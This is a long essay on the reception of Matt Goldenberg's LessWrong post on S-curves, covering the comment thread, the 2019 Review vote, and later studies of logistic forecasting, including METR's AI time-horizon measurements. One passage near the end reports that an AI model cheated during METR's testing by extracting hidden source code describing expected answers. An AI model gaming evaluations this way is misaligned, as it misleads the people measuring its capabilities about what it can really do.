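# How LessWrong readers received Matt Goldenberg's "S-Curves for Trend Forecasting"

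## The post and its first readers in 2019

An S-curve shows growth that speeds up, then slows and levels off. Mathematicians call the shape a sigmoid, and its standard form a logistic curve. The spread of a new technology often looks like this, and so does the running total of cases in an epidemic, or the size of an animal population filling its territory. Forecasters care about the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, and the ceiling, where the curve flattens out. A forecaster who knew both in advance could predict roughly when a trend will begin to fade and how far it will go.

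*S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* is a short guide to the idea that Matt Goldenberg posted on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, on 23 January 2019. In a December 2024 copy of LessWrong's archive, the post has 23 comments and 113 karma, a score based on users' votes. Only three of the fifty posts on the same archive page have more karma. Goldenberg's post from two weeks earlier, on a technique for learning a new skill from three books, has over 200 karma on LessWrong.

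Goldenberg writes on LessWrong under the username mr-hire and now uses the display name Trinley Goldenberg. In 2019 Goldenberg spent time at the EA Hotel, which gave subsidised lodging to people working on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *EA Hotel Fundraiser 6* (2019), the hotel's list of its residents' work, names Goldenberg as organiser and instructor of a rationality workshop that June.

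Goldenberg revised the post after LessWrong's 2019 Review, a retrospective on that year's posts, so the text now online differs slightly from the one its first readers saw. The definition of an S-curve and the warning against mistaking S-curves for exponential growth were certainly in the original, since people quoted them at the time. Early comments also show that the first version covered several curves named after people. The original wording of much of the remaining detail is uncertain.

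### The argument

Goldenberg explains the S-curve with two factors. The first is positive feedback, where growth makes further growth easier. When a household buys a radio, its neighbours hear about radios, and some of them buy one too. This steepens the curve. The second factor is a constraint, such as a high price or a product that most people find too hard to use. As the constraint slows growth, the curve flattens.

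If somebody removes the constraint, the feedback starts again and growth resumes until it reaches another constraint. A long run of progress is therefore a stack of S-curves, each beginning roughly where the last one flattened.

Goldenberg thinks that people who lack this picture make two mistakes, often one after the other. They mistake the steep part of an S-curve for exponential growth, which multiplies by the same factor in every period and has no ceiling. When the trend later slows down, they conclude that it is finished, though it may only have reached one constraint among several. Both warnings are sound, but the first is a reason to expect a slowdown and the second is a reason not to read too much into one, so a forecaster still has to find out which applies to a given trend.

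Goldenberg next distinguishes two kinds of S-curve. A diffusion S-curve tracks the spread of an idea, practice or technology through a population, such as the share of US households that own a given appliance. Word of mouth provides the feedback, and the constraints include price and ease of use. Small curves for particular groups of buyers add up to a large curve for the whole market. An evolution S-curve tracks the improvement of a technology's useful properties, and Goldenberg's example is the speed of computer hardware. The feedback comes from the expertise that people gain as the technology spreads. The constraint is some basic assumption of the design, which engineers can refine only so far before they need a new one.

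The two kinds of curve affect each other. A faster or simpler product can attract buyers who had no use for the old one, and new users find new uses, which prompt improvements. But Goldenberg sees no reason for the two curves to level off together. Computers can keep getting faster even after nearly every home has one. Someone who concludes that a technology has "reached its final form" because its market is saturated has confused the two curves.

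Goldenberg adds patterns from business writing to these curves. Everett Rogers, a communication scholar, divided the people who adopt an innovation into five groups: innovators, early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and laggards. Geoffrey Moore used the name "the chasm" for the gap between early adopters and the more demanding early majority, where many technologies get stuck. Goldenberg concludes that a small, eccentric user base, such as cryptocurrency's, is poor evidence that a technology will stay small, and that a long stall after the chasm is better evidence that the market is full.

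The reasoning about small user bases is correct but limited. Most technologies that succeed have an eccentric early phase, but so do many that fail, so having one does little to show whether a technology will succeed. It therefore gives enthusiasts no grounds for optimism either.

Goldenberg takes his pattern for evolution curves from Simon Wardley, who studies how software becomes a commodity. An innovation begins as a prototype, then firms build custom versions, later they sell competing products, and finally they sell nearly identical commodities. Goldenberg uses this pattern to argue against analysts who assumed that companies would keep selling machine learning as distinct, competing products. He predicts that it will become a utility instead. The Windermere Buying Hierarchy is a similar sequence of what developers try to improve: first whether the technology works at all, then reliability,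 convenience and finally price. If a technology is still at the beginning of that sequence, it is premature to complain that it costs too much.

All of this advice depends on knowing where a technology is on its curve. The complaint about price, for example, is premature early on but reasonable later. Goldenberg makes a similar point about complexity. An innovation that keeps getting more complicated for ever smaller gains may be a dead end, or it may be near the middle of its curve, with simplification still to come. Goldenberg writes that telling these apart takes "other indicators" that the curve is near its end, but does not say what they are.

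Goldenberg opens the revised post by warning that research on innovation and business is "notoriously low quality" and that readers should treat the ideas accordingly. But Goldenberg also argues that the findings are consistent, since researchers using quite different methods keep reporting the same curve. Goldenberg made the same argument in the comments, where a reader questioned it.

### Curation and the first comments

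The initial reception was warm. A LessWrong moderator curated the post (selected it for wider attention) and praised it for having "distilled a lot of complex ideas into something short and accessible". The moderator's one small complaint was that it would have helped to link to a more detailed standard reference for each curve, especially those named after people. The current version recommends a book, article or course for nearly every pattern, so Goldenberg evidently acted on this at some point.

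Another reader quoted the passage on exponential growth and thanked Goldenberg for it, writing that the point was "obvious in hindsight" but had never been quite clear before. Three months later the same reader returned to the thread, found it strange that such an obvious point had ever seemed new, and decided that the post must have taught something "in a way that stuck". This is probably the best evidence from 2019 that the post changed how anyone thought, though the reader described learning a distinction and did not report a better forecast as a result.

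In reply to that comment, one reader worried that people who believe all growth must level off may accept a plateau they could have overcome. The reader was thinking of economic growth, where many assume that fast-growing poor countries will end up growing as slowly as Japan, Europe or the United States. The reader welcomed Goldenberg's emphasis on breaking constraints as a departure from this fatalism.

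One reader recommended Eugene Wei's essay "Invisible Asymptotes". Wei was a planner at Amazon in its early years, and part of his job was to find the ceiling that the company's growth would hit if it carried on as before. Amazon asked people who had just placed an order why they did not buy more often, and hired a research firm to question people who had never bought from it. Both groups cited shipping fees. Showing customers that they were saving money even with the fee included made no difference.

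Amazon first offered free shipping on orders of $25 or more. Customers then ordered less often, waiting until they had enough in the basket to qualify. The company next introduced Prime, which had customers pay for shipping in advance, and according to Wei, demand rose dramatically.

Wei's story has the structure that Goldenberg describes, with feedback, a constraint, and renewed growth once the constraint is gone. It also includes a way to find the constraint before growth stops, which Goldenberg's patterns lack. Amazon found the constraint by asking people, not by studying the shape of its sales curve. A single success recounted afterwards by an insider is limited evidence, and Wei admits that nobody could model in advance what Prime would do to demand. Goldenberg replied that he had meant to include the idea of getting ahead of constraints in the post, but it "didn't really seem to fit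 anywhere". The omission is unfortunate, because forecasters need that idea most. The current version of the post recommends Wei's essay near the top.

A few other writers linked to the post in 2019. One link was in the EA Hotel's March list of its own residents' output, so it was not independent praise. The most substantial use came in June, when Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson published *A case for strategy research* (2019) for Convergence, an organisation that studies how to reduce risks to humanity's survival. They borrowed Goldenberg's definition of an S-curve almost word for word and applied it to research.

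Rozendal and colleagues distinguish research on values (what to aim for), strategy (how best to achieve it) and tactics (how to carry out the plan). They propose that the total value of each kind follows an S-curve as a field matures. Strategy research starts slowly because the values are still unsettled and the problems are vague and tangled. As those difficulties ease, each good piece of work raises several new questions, and progress accelerates. It slows again once researchers have either answered the big questions or found them intractable, and an extra hour is then better spent on tactics. They judge that work on existential risk is still at the stage where strategy research is most valuable.

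The paper draws on the post but changes its model. In Goldenberg's version, the constraint flattens the curve at the end. Rozendal and colleagues also put constraints at the beginning to explain the slow start, which Goldenberg's version doesn't need because feedback has little effect while the thing that grows is still small. They use the S-curve to structure their argument about priorities, but they offer no measurements of research value over time, so the paper is not evidence that research value follows an S-curve.

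### "Is this falsifiable?"

The reader who raised the hardest questions in the thread asked how to recognise a trend that is not made of S-curves. The reader also asked how the curves help anyone make predictions or know when not to try, and whether the idea is falsifiable.

Goldenberg took the last question first and conceded a good deal. Innovation research is hard to falsify, and people who work in it are prone to "just-so stories and post-hoc justifications". What Goldenberg found compelling was how often the same curve appears to people who are looking for different things, and the reply gave five examples:

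- Everett Rogers wanted to know how ideas spread, and measured the ownership of technologies such as radio and television.
- Clayton Christensen wanted to know how new firms overtake established ones. Goldenberg says that Christensen chose the transistor market because it moved quickly and was easy to measure. (Christensen's best-known study is in fact of disk drives.)
- Carlota Perez used historical records to map the broad social shifts that follow major innovations.
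- Genrikh Altshuller read thousands of patents in search of patterns in how engineers invent.
- Simon Wardley sorted news stories about technologies that had become commodities, and plotted how frequent each type of story was.

All five, Goldenberg says, found S-curves.

The list supports the claim that S-curves recur, because different methods produced the same shape. If only Rogers had found the curve, one might suspect a quirk of household surveys, but that is harder to believe when patents and news stories show it too.

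The evidence supports the proposed mechanism less well. The share of households that own a television, for example, starts near zero and cannot exceed 100 per cent. If ownership rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as few households remain without one, the graph will be S-shaped whether the cause was word of mouth, falling prices or better programmes. The examples also suffer from selection bias, because radio and television caught on and Wardley's news stories concerned technologies that had already become commodities. Starting with successes does not show how many other technologies made a promising start and then stopped spreading.

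The main difficulty in using these studies for forecasting is that they are retrospective. Rogers could see the whole history of radio ownership, including where it levelled off, which a forecaster halfway up the curve cannot. Five scholars may agree on the shape of completed curves and still be unable to predict when the next bend will come, and Goldenberg's reply gives no example of any of them doing so.

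Stacking S-curves makes the question of falsifiability even harder. Any slowdown can be explained as the trend meeting a constraint, and any later acceleration as someone breaking that constraint and starting a new S-curve. Almost any history of growth fits this description in hindsight, so the description alone is not testable. To make it testable, a forecaster would have to name the constraint in advance and say roughly when it will start to matter.

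Asked how to recognise exceptions, Goldenberg called the S-curve a "fake framework", a rough model that one uses without supposing it to be strictly true. It works best where growth reinforces itself and something limits it, and it deserves less weight where those features are weak. On this account, a sensible forecaster compares a situation with many such frameworks, asks how well each one applies, and spreads probability over the possible outcomes accordingly. This is a reasonable way to use a rough model. It also shifts the discussion from whether the idea is true to whether it is useful, which depends on how the forecasts turn out. LessWrong's *forecasting and prediction* topic page describes forecasting as making statements about what will happen and then scoring them.

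Goldenberg said that the curves help with prediction because their patterns give an idea of a technology's most likely future, and linked to a LessWrong question that the patterns had made easier to understand and predict. A February 2019 discussion on the site gives an example of the method. Somebody had asked why an old proposal to run computers as internal markets, in which programs would pay one another for storage and processor time, had never become popular. Goldenberg answered that suppliers can sell something as a utility only once people understand it well enough that its underlying design will stop changing. In Goldenberg's view, data storage had more or less reached that point, and computing time would be next, followed by common functions such as user logins. Goldenberg called S-curves and Wardley's stages "key" to seeing where this was going.

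That prediction is more specific than anything in the reply about falsifiability. It gives an order of events and a reason for that order, but no dates, so a critic could show it was wrong only if the events happened in a different order.

### The constraint that nobody was watching

Another commenter fully accepted the S-curve, arguing that growth in a finite system will always follow one. The difficulty, in this reader's view, is detecting the rate-limiting factor, or constraint. For bacteria in a dish, it might be food, space or the removal of waste, and it is hard to be sure one has thought of every possibility. Someone who believes food is the limit might predict six hours of growth, but the culture could slow after three because waste products have begun to kill the bacteria.

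This simple example explains why forecasts fail better than anything else in the thread. The forecaster has the right general theory and has correctly identified a real constraint, but the forecast fails because another constraint takes effect sooner. The error can be large. If the bacteria double every half hour, the missing three hours contain six doublings, and a forecaster who expected them will overestimate the final population 64-fold. Counting the bacteria more carefully during the first two hours would not have helped much, because a culture that is about to run into its own waste looks very like one that has hours of growth ahead of it. The forecaster needed to measure the waste. Amazon's surveys worked because they, too, looked directly for the obstacle.

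The commenter then explained why people so often mistake the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, early growth is close to a straight line. A trend can stay on that line for a long time, while people write articles saying it will continue forever. A forecaster who does not know the limiting factor is tempted to extend the line, "only to get burned later on". Goldenberg agreed, and said that seeing this mistake everywhere was one reason for writing the post. Goldenberg added that people also make the opposite mistake, treating a trend as a single S-curve and declaring it over at the first slowdown.

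The two of them also agreed that identifying a constraint shows where to direct effort. But the commenter noted that several constraints can hold growth back at once, which is why people complain that growth has not returned after they overcame an obstacle. Slowing growth is much easier, because it only takes pressure on any one limiting factor. This complicates the picture of stacked curves, in which engineers remove one constraint and the next curve begins. They may have to remove three before growth resumes, and the first two successes will look like failures to outsiders.

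The commenter was nonetheless hopeful about computer hardware, and found it unsurprising that the industry kept overcoming its constraints, given that "a veritable army of engineers" was working on the problem. That is a plausible explanation of past progress, but a reader in 2019 could not have used it to predict which limit would come next or how long the engineers would need to get past it.

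## The 2019 Review: nomination, reviews and vote

In December 2020, nearly two years after Goldenberg's post appeared, LessWrong's users began looking back over everything published on the site in 2019. The moderators delay the review on purpose. *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (2020), their announcement, describes comments and upvotes as "ephemeral and frequently news-driven", and the moderators hope that a year later people can tell how an idea has affected them. They also wanted to reward authors whose work had lasted, learn what the community thought of its most important posts, and choose essays for a printed book.

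### How the Review worked

From 1 to 14 December, anyone who had registered before 2019 could nominate a post. Posts with at least two nominations moved to the review stage, which lasted until 11 January and in which any user could write reviews. The organisers suggested questions for reviewers, such as whether the post had been useful, whether its reasoning was sound and how the author could improve it. They also encouraged authors to update their posts in response. Posts with at least one review went on to the vote, which ran from 12 to 26 January 2021 and was again open only to people who had registered before 2019.

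Each voter had 500 points to spend under a system called quadratic voting. The first vote for a post used one point, the second used two more, the third three more, and so on, so four votes used 10 points and eight used 36. Backing a favourite strongly therefore left much less to spend on other posts. Votes against a post used the same number of points as votes for it.

Voters could also sort the posts into five categories, from "No" to "Crucial", and let the site convert these into votes. Only the differences between a voter's ratings counted, so someone who rated everything "Crucial" had no more influence than someone who rated everything "Good". The organisers planned to produce one ranking from all voters and another from users with at least 1,000 karma, and to give the second more weight when choosing essays for the book.

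### The nominations

Goldenberg's post received two nominations, the minimum it needed. One nominator wrote that S-curves had "remained important to my understanding of the world" and that the post was still a good introduction to them. The same nominator was unsure of having consciously thought about S-curves often enough. The other, who had thanked Goldenberg in 2019 for the passage on exponential growth, pointed back to that comment. Both nominators remembered the concept, but neither mentioned a prediction that it had changed.

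Another reader, who had apparently missed the post in 2019, was more enthusiastic, calling it "a gem", wishing they had found it ten years earlier, and recommending it to everyone interested in forecasting technology. This comment was probably not a nomination, since a mirror of LessWrong shows the two nominations directly under the post's text and this comment is not with them.

It is still the most relevant endorsement in the thread, because the reader had some forecasting experience. That experience had also made the post "mostly old news" to them. If forecasters learn these ideas through practice anyway, the post could save a beginner some time but would be less useful to someone who already makes forecasts.

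### What the reviewers thought

Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific LessWrong essayist, had long known about S-curves and found the post well explained, with good information for newcomers and "a few useful nuggets" for everyone else. Mowshowitz was very glad the post existed but did not think it essential enough for the book.

This complaint is about novelty, but Mowshowitz admitted that it was hard to say how big an insight the post would be for others. The same difficulty comes up elsewhere in *Zvi's 2019 Reviews*, a list of Mowshowitz's reviews. Mowshowitz wanted to know whether a post about "gears", LessWrong's word for the inner workings of a model, explained the idea better for some group of readers, but found it hard to imagine not already knowing the idea. Another post described a real effect that people often overlook. Mowshowitz thought the post was important if it had led others to notice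 the effect, and otherwise "not worth the space".

Goldenberg's post has a modest case for inclusion by that standard. At least one person nominated it because they had learned from it to tell an S-curve from an exponential, but one such report is weak support when more than a hundred other posts are candidates for the same book.

A user called Hamnox also reviewed the post, and agreed that the concept was important but found the post "very light on backing evidence and references". Hamnox wanted fewer examples from innovation and more about systems and networks. Another commenter in the thread attributed S-curves to the way networks operate and pointed to the work of the physicist Geoffrey West. Hamnox also complained that image links were broken and that Goldenberg had used "evolution" for things other than breeding populations.

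The lack of evidence is the most serious of these criticisms, because a reader who doubts that innovations follow these patterns needs some way to check. A post can be useful even if its ideas weren't new to Mowshowitz, and a broken link is quick to fix. The broken images may have made the lack of evidence worse, because the only data in the current version are in its graphs, one of household technologies and one of hardware speed.

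In 2019, a reader asked Goldenberg whether S-curves help anyone predict. Neither reviewer pressed that question. Hamnox came closest, but the complaint was about the support for the post's claims.

### Goldenberg's self-review

Goldenberg gave the harshest assessment, in a self-review beneath the post. Goldenberg explained that the post began as a response to mistakes that rationalists, as many LessWrong users call themselves, were making when they predicted trends and innovation. Goldenberg had assumed that explaining the models they lacked would help correct those mistakes, but now considered this "a bit naive".

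Goldenberg thought that learning a new model does not automatically change the beliefs a person already holds. Someone can understand S-curves and still keep an old forecast that ignores them, because nothing has prompted them to revisit it. Goldenberg thought the post should have given specific examples of reasoning that goes wrong without these models. It had done so in only one place, presumably the warning about exponential growth, and that was the part with the most impact.

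The thread supports this diagnosis, since that warning is the only specific passage any reader there reported learning from. One reader, replying to the self-review, also agreed with the proposed remedy, saying they had liked the post but expected to learn something useful from concrete examples.

Goldenberg agreed with Mowshowitz that the post did not belong in the book as it stood. Mowshowitz doubted that the idea was essential, whereas Goldenberg thought the post did too little to change how people reason. A rewrite could fix the second problem, and Goldenberg believed an improved version might well be useful.

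Goldenberg also accepted Hamnox's points about resources and images, but not the one about the word "evolution". Goldenberg argued that the word covers any change over time and that cosmologists use it that way. Goldenberg added in the self-review that "Eliezer is just wrong here", referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, who had objected to applying the biological concept to things like corporations. Goldenberg's argument is stronger, since astronomers routinely discuss the evolution of stars and nothing in the post depends on natural selection.

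### The revision

Goldenberg later added a note to the self-review saying the changes were done. The current text has eight passages labelled "Common Mistake" and ten labelled "Recommended Resource". Goldenberg said the original gave an example of faulty reasoning in only one place, so most of the other seven "Common Mistake" passages were probably added in the revision. Hamnox and the moderator who curated the post in 2019 had both asked for resources. The ones Goldenberg added are uneven. Goldenberg admits to not having read one of the recommended books, and for the Windermere Buying Hierarchy reports only not having found a good source.

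One of the mistakes is assuming that the biggest company will win because it has the most resources. Goldenberg answers this with Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation. An established firm may keep improving its product for its most lucrative customers until it offers more than ordinary buyers need. A rival can then win over ordinary buyers with a product that performs worse by the old measure but is simpler to use. Goldenberg concedes that such upsets are much rarer than ordinary improvements, so betting on the big company is often reasonable.

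Another mistake is to dismiss a technology because people once overhyped it. The Gartner Hype Cycle describes how media expectations run ahead of what a new technology can already do. Goldenberg argues that almost all popular technologies were overhyped at some point, so past hype is weak evidence against any one of them. Forecasters should instead compare the hype with how far the technology has developed.

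In five of the eight passages, Goldenberg warns against dismissing a technology too early because its market is full, its users are few, its design has become complicated, its publicity was once inflated, or it is still unreliable or expensive. Only the passage on exponential growth is a warning against expecting too much growth. Goldenberg qualifies the warnings and acknowledges that some technologies stay niche or fail. But a reader who remembered only the headings would become more optimistic about new technologies, which helps only if that reader was too pessimistic before.

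The revision only partly does what the self-review called for. Goldenberg describes types of bad argument, often adding that they are common, but does not quote anyone's forecast or report how it turned out. The revision uses cryptocurrency and machine learning as illustrations, but in early 2021 nobody could know how either would turn out. A reader can learn from these passages to recognise a suspicious argument, but would need cases with known outcomes to find out whether people who argue that way forecast badly.

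Voters may never have seen these changes. Goldenberg responds to both Mowshowitz and Hamnox in his self-review, so he revised the post after their reviews, but it is unclear whether he did so before voting closed. Even if he did, anyone who voted early or did not reread the post would have missed the changes. One voter said they had thought somewhat seriously about a third to a half of the posts and relied on vague memories for the rest. The vote is therefore best treated as a judgement on the original version.

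### The vote

Raymond Arnold and Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team published the outcome on 1 February 2021 in *2019 review voting results*. Of the 88 voters, 61 had at least 1,000 karma. Goldenberg's post came 99th in the ranking by those 61. The table has 115 places, although Arnold refers to 116 posts in his introduction.

That is a low rank in a strong field. Only 121 posts, a minority of the year's output, had received enough nominations to reach the review stage. One commenter on the results had wanted to upvote every candidate and thought that even the posts at the bottom were "still really excellent". Because only relative votes mattered, people could like Goldenberg's post and still give it nothing, or even vote against it, to help posts they valued more. Its rank shows that voters preferred most of the other candidates, but not how many of them thought it was bad.

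Abstentions probably do not explain the result. Some voters left a post at zero when they felt unable to judge it, and because LessWrong summed the votes, a post that many people skipped could have ranked lower. But a commenter who ranked the posts by average vote got almost the same order.

The choice of voters probably mattered more. Every voter had held an account for at least two years, and the 61 whose ranking counted most were among the site's more established users. Many of them, like Mowshowitz, would have known about S-curves already. Goldenberg's post was an introduction, and even one reader who learned from it soon found its main point obvious. The ranking is a fair guide to the post's value to LessWrong's regulars, but it probably understates its value to newcomers.

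Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, which also deals with a growth trend that stopped accelerating, came tenth, so the subject itself did not put voters off. Alexander examines one trend, the long acceleration of world population and economic growth, and argues that it ended at a particular time. This fits Goldenberg's view that a post needs specific cases to make an impression, though the comparison is not decisive because Alexander is one of the community's most popular writers.

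The post thus finished near the bottom despite being curated and having plenty of karma. This was not unusual. Habryka reported little correlation between karma and votes in either of the first two Reviews. He took this as a sign that the exercise was worth the effort, since the moderators would have learned little from a ranking that reproduced the karma scores.

The organisers used the vote as a major guide in choosing essays for *The Engines of Cognition*, a set of four small books that Ben Pace announced in *Book Launch* in December 2021. According to LessWrong, the set contains over fifty essays. The computer scientist Gasarch (2022) reviewed it and praised many of the essays for raising points that were new to an outside reader or offering interesting thoughts on familiar topics. Goldenberg's post was almost certainly not in the set, because the editors would have had to pass over dozens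 of higher-ranked posts to include it, and its own author had advised against it.

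## Whether S-curves can predict: evidence from 2020 to 2026

In 2019 a reader asked Goldenberg how S-curves help anyone make predictions, and neither the thread nor the 2019 Review settled the question. Better evidence has since appeared on whether someone who has seen only the first part of an S-curve can predict the rest, though it concerns S-curves in general, not Goldenberg's post.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

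The standard logistic curve has the formula

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

where t is time, L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate and t0 is the inflection point, at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. A forecaster who knew L, k and t0 could draw the whole future of the trend.

Well before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is nearly the exponential L·e^(k(t - t0)). A change in L can then cancel a change in t0. For example, multiplying the ceiling by ten and moving the inflection point later by (ln 10)/k leaves the exponential unchanged.

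Suppose two curves both have k = 1. Curve A has L = 100 and t0 = 5, and curve B has L = 1,000 and t0 = 5 + ln 10 ≈ 7.30.

| Time | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4.74 | 4.95 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 35.5 |
| 10 | 99 | 937 |

At t = 2 the curves differ by less than 5 per cent, which a small measurement error could hide. At t = 10 one is more than nine times as high as the other. The date of the inflection point is less uncertain than its height, because a tenfold higher ceiling delays it by only 3.3 doublings. For a trend that doubles every four months, that is still about thirteen months.

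With perfect measurements, three points would be enough to calculate L, k and t0. Real measurements contain errors, which can make the fitted curve unreliable for prediction. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, call this problem data-science "folklore" and cite several earlier warnings, including a 2020 demonstration by Constance Crozier.

Crozier picked an S-curve at random, generated points from it with random errors, and had a computer find the best-fitting S-curve each time more points were added. The fit was very poor during the exponential phase. It was still wrong after more than 40 points, when the curve was climbing in almost a straight line, and became accurate only once the data began to level off. This test was easier than forecasting a real trend, because the data were known to come from an S-curve. Crozier tested only one curve, so the result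 illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how bad it usually is.

### "Sigmoids behaving badly"

Sandberg and colleagues cite Goldenberg's post once, as an example of S-curves in trend forecasting, and do not discuss its argument. Their main finding, about S-curves in general, is that forecasts tend to be poor unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling, and the reverse is true of late data.

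In one experiment they simulated an epidemic and fitted a logistic curve to the running total of cases at successive dates. Until the real inflection point, around day 20, the estimated one stayed close to the day the forecast was made. Someone relying on these fits would have repeatedly predicted that new cases were about to peak.

More data will not always help. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even an infinite number of perfect measurements taken before that point would not help predict the ceiling.

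They also simulated two epidemics in a population split into a small group (10 per cent) and a large one (90 per cent). In one epidemic, 30 per cent of the small group and 80 per cent of the large group are immune, and everyone who catches the disease becomes infectious after a day. In the other, 10 per cent of the small group and nobody in the large group is immune, but people in the large group take ten days to become infectious. The case counts match for about 18 days and then diverge sharply.

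Sandberg and colleagues connect this to Rogers's groups of adopters. Early sales come entirely from innovators and early adopters. If the majority behaves differently, forecasters cannot tell from those sales how many people will eventually buy. The chasm in Goldenberg's post is a gap between early adopters and the majority, so the post contains a reason to distrust curves fitted to early sales.

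The real cases in the paper support the same conclusion. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed study used a logistic model to predict a peak in late October and a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times that. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising. These are examples of failure, though, and Sandberg and colleagues had no comprehensive set of forecasts to calculate a failure rate from.

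Their main remedy is to know as much as possible about the process behind the curve. To show that this helps, they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy readings, all from before the inflection point. The true ceiling was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because they began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, which made the average estimate correct before they used any data. The estimates also varied more when the growth rate was known, with a standard deviation of 0.19 against 0.14, so a forecaster with only one set of readings might have gained nothing.

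Knowing the ceiling from another source is a better remedy. A disease, for example, cannot infect more people than there are. Sandberg and colleagues note that when nothing outside the data limits the ceiling, early estimates of it drift towards twice the current level, and they suggest treating these estimates as a lower bound. They suggest the same for an early estimate of the inflection point, but admit that this is not very informative, as the forecaster learns only that the inflection point may still be ahead.

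### Forecasts that bent too soon

Experts who do not fit logistic curves can also expect the bend too early. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) gives second place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" to the solar power forecasts in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*. By his account, the forecasters expected installations to level off every year, but installations kept growing at the same rate. Third place goes to the United Nations for repeatedly predicting that the fall in birth rates was about to slow. Alexander accepts that birth rates must flatten eventually and that South Korea's may have done so last year. The mistake was to assume that the bend would come just when the forecasters began to find the trend excessive.

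First place goes to a team from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, for its forecast of an AI measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's "50% time horizon" as the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR had found that the horizon grew exponentially from 2019.

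The Wharton team disagreed in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). They fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that the inflection point had already passed. They also built a more complex model that splits AI ability into base and reasoning capabilities, lets each improve at its own rate, and multiplies the two. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten.

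The team presented this as a plausible alternative and said their aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". They acknowledged that they had tested their models only on the data used to build them, that these models had more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that multiplying the two capabilities was an assumption. These limitations are serious, and the first is the one Sandberg and colleagues warn about, since a good fit to past data reveals little about where an S-curve will end.

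METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its trend. It has seen no slowdown, and when only the left side of the curve is visible, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

### What later models scored

The simpler Wharton forecast was easy to test. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so a trend past that point cannot double again. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that in mid-January the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A logistic curve that was at about five hours and already past its inflection point would level off below ten hours.

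METR estimated about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Alexander shows this score against the Wharton curve as proof that the team had declared the bend too early. The score was weaker evidence than it appeared, because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was still compatible with a ceiling of ten hours.

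The width of that interval comes from a similar problem with S-curves. To calculate a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. This works well when the model succeeds at most short tasks and fails at most long ones, because the data then cover both sides of the midpoint. As models improve, there are fewer failures to measure. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

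Cheating made the scores even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

METR published a major update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its evidence on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can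 complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes these figures from the technology news site The Information.

A working week is about forty hours, which is eight times the longest horizon in January and about four times the ceiling implied by an inflection point that had already passed. The more elaborate Wharton model also looks wrong, since its curve should have begun to flatten after July. Growth may still slow, but later than the team predicted.

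Exponential forecasts were also too low. Cotra calculated in January that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent progress had perhaps been faster, so Cotra guessed 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and AI researchers had also underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Extending the exponential trend was more accurate than predicting a slowdown, but it missed an acceleration, which neither a single exponential nor a single S-curve allows for.

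The growth rate in METR's trend seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. However, a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

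The shape of the curve also depends on what the vertical axis measures, and steady exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete need not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

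A longer horizon on METR's tasks also doesn't mean equal progress at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. This doesn't vindicate the Wharton forecast, which was about METR's data, but it is a good reason not to read METR's curve as a forecast of what AI will do in offices and laboratories.

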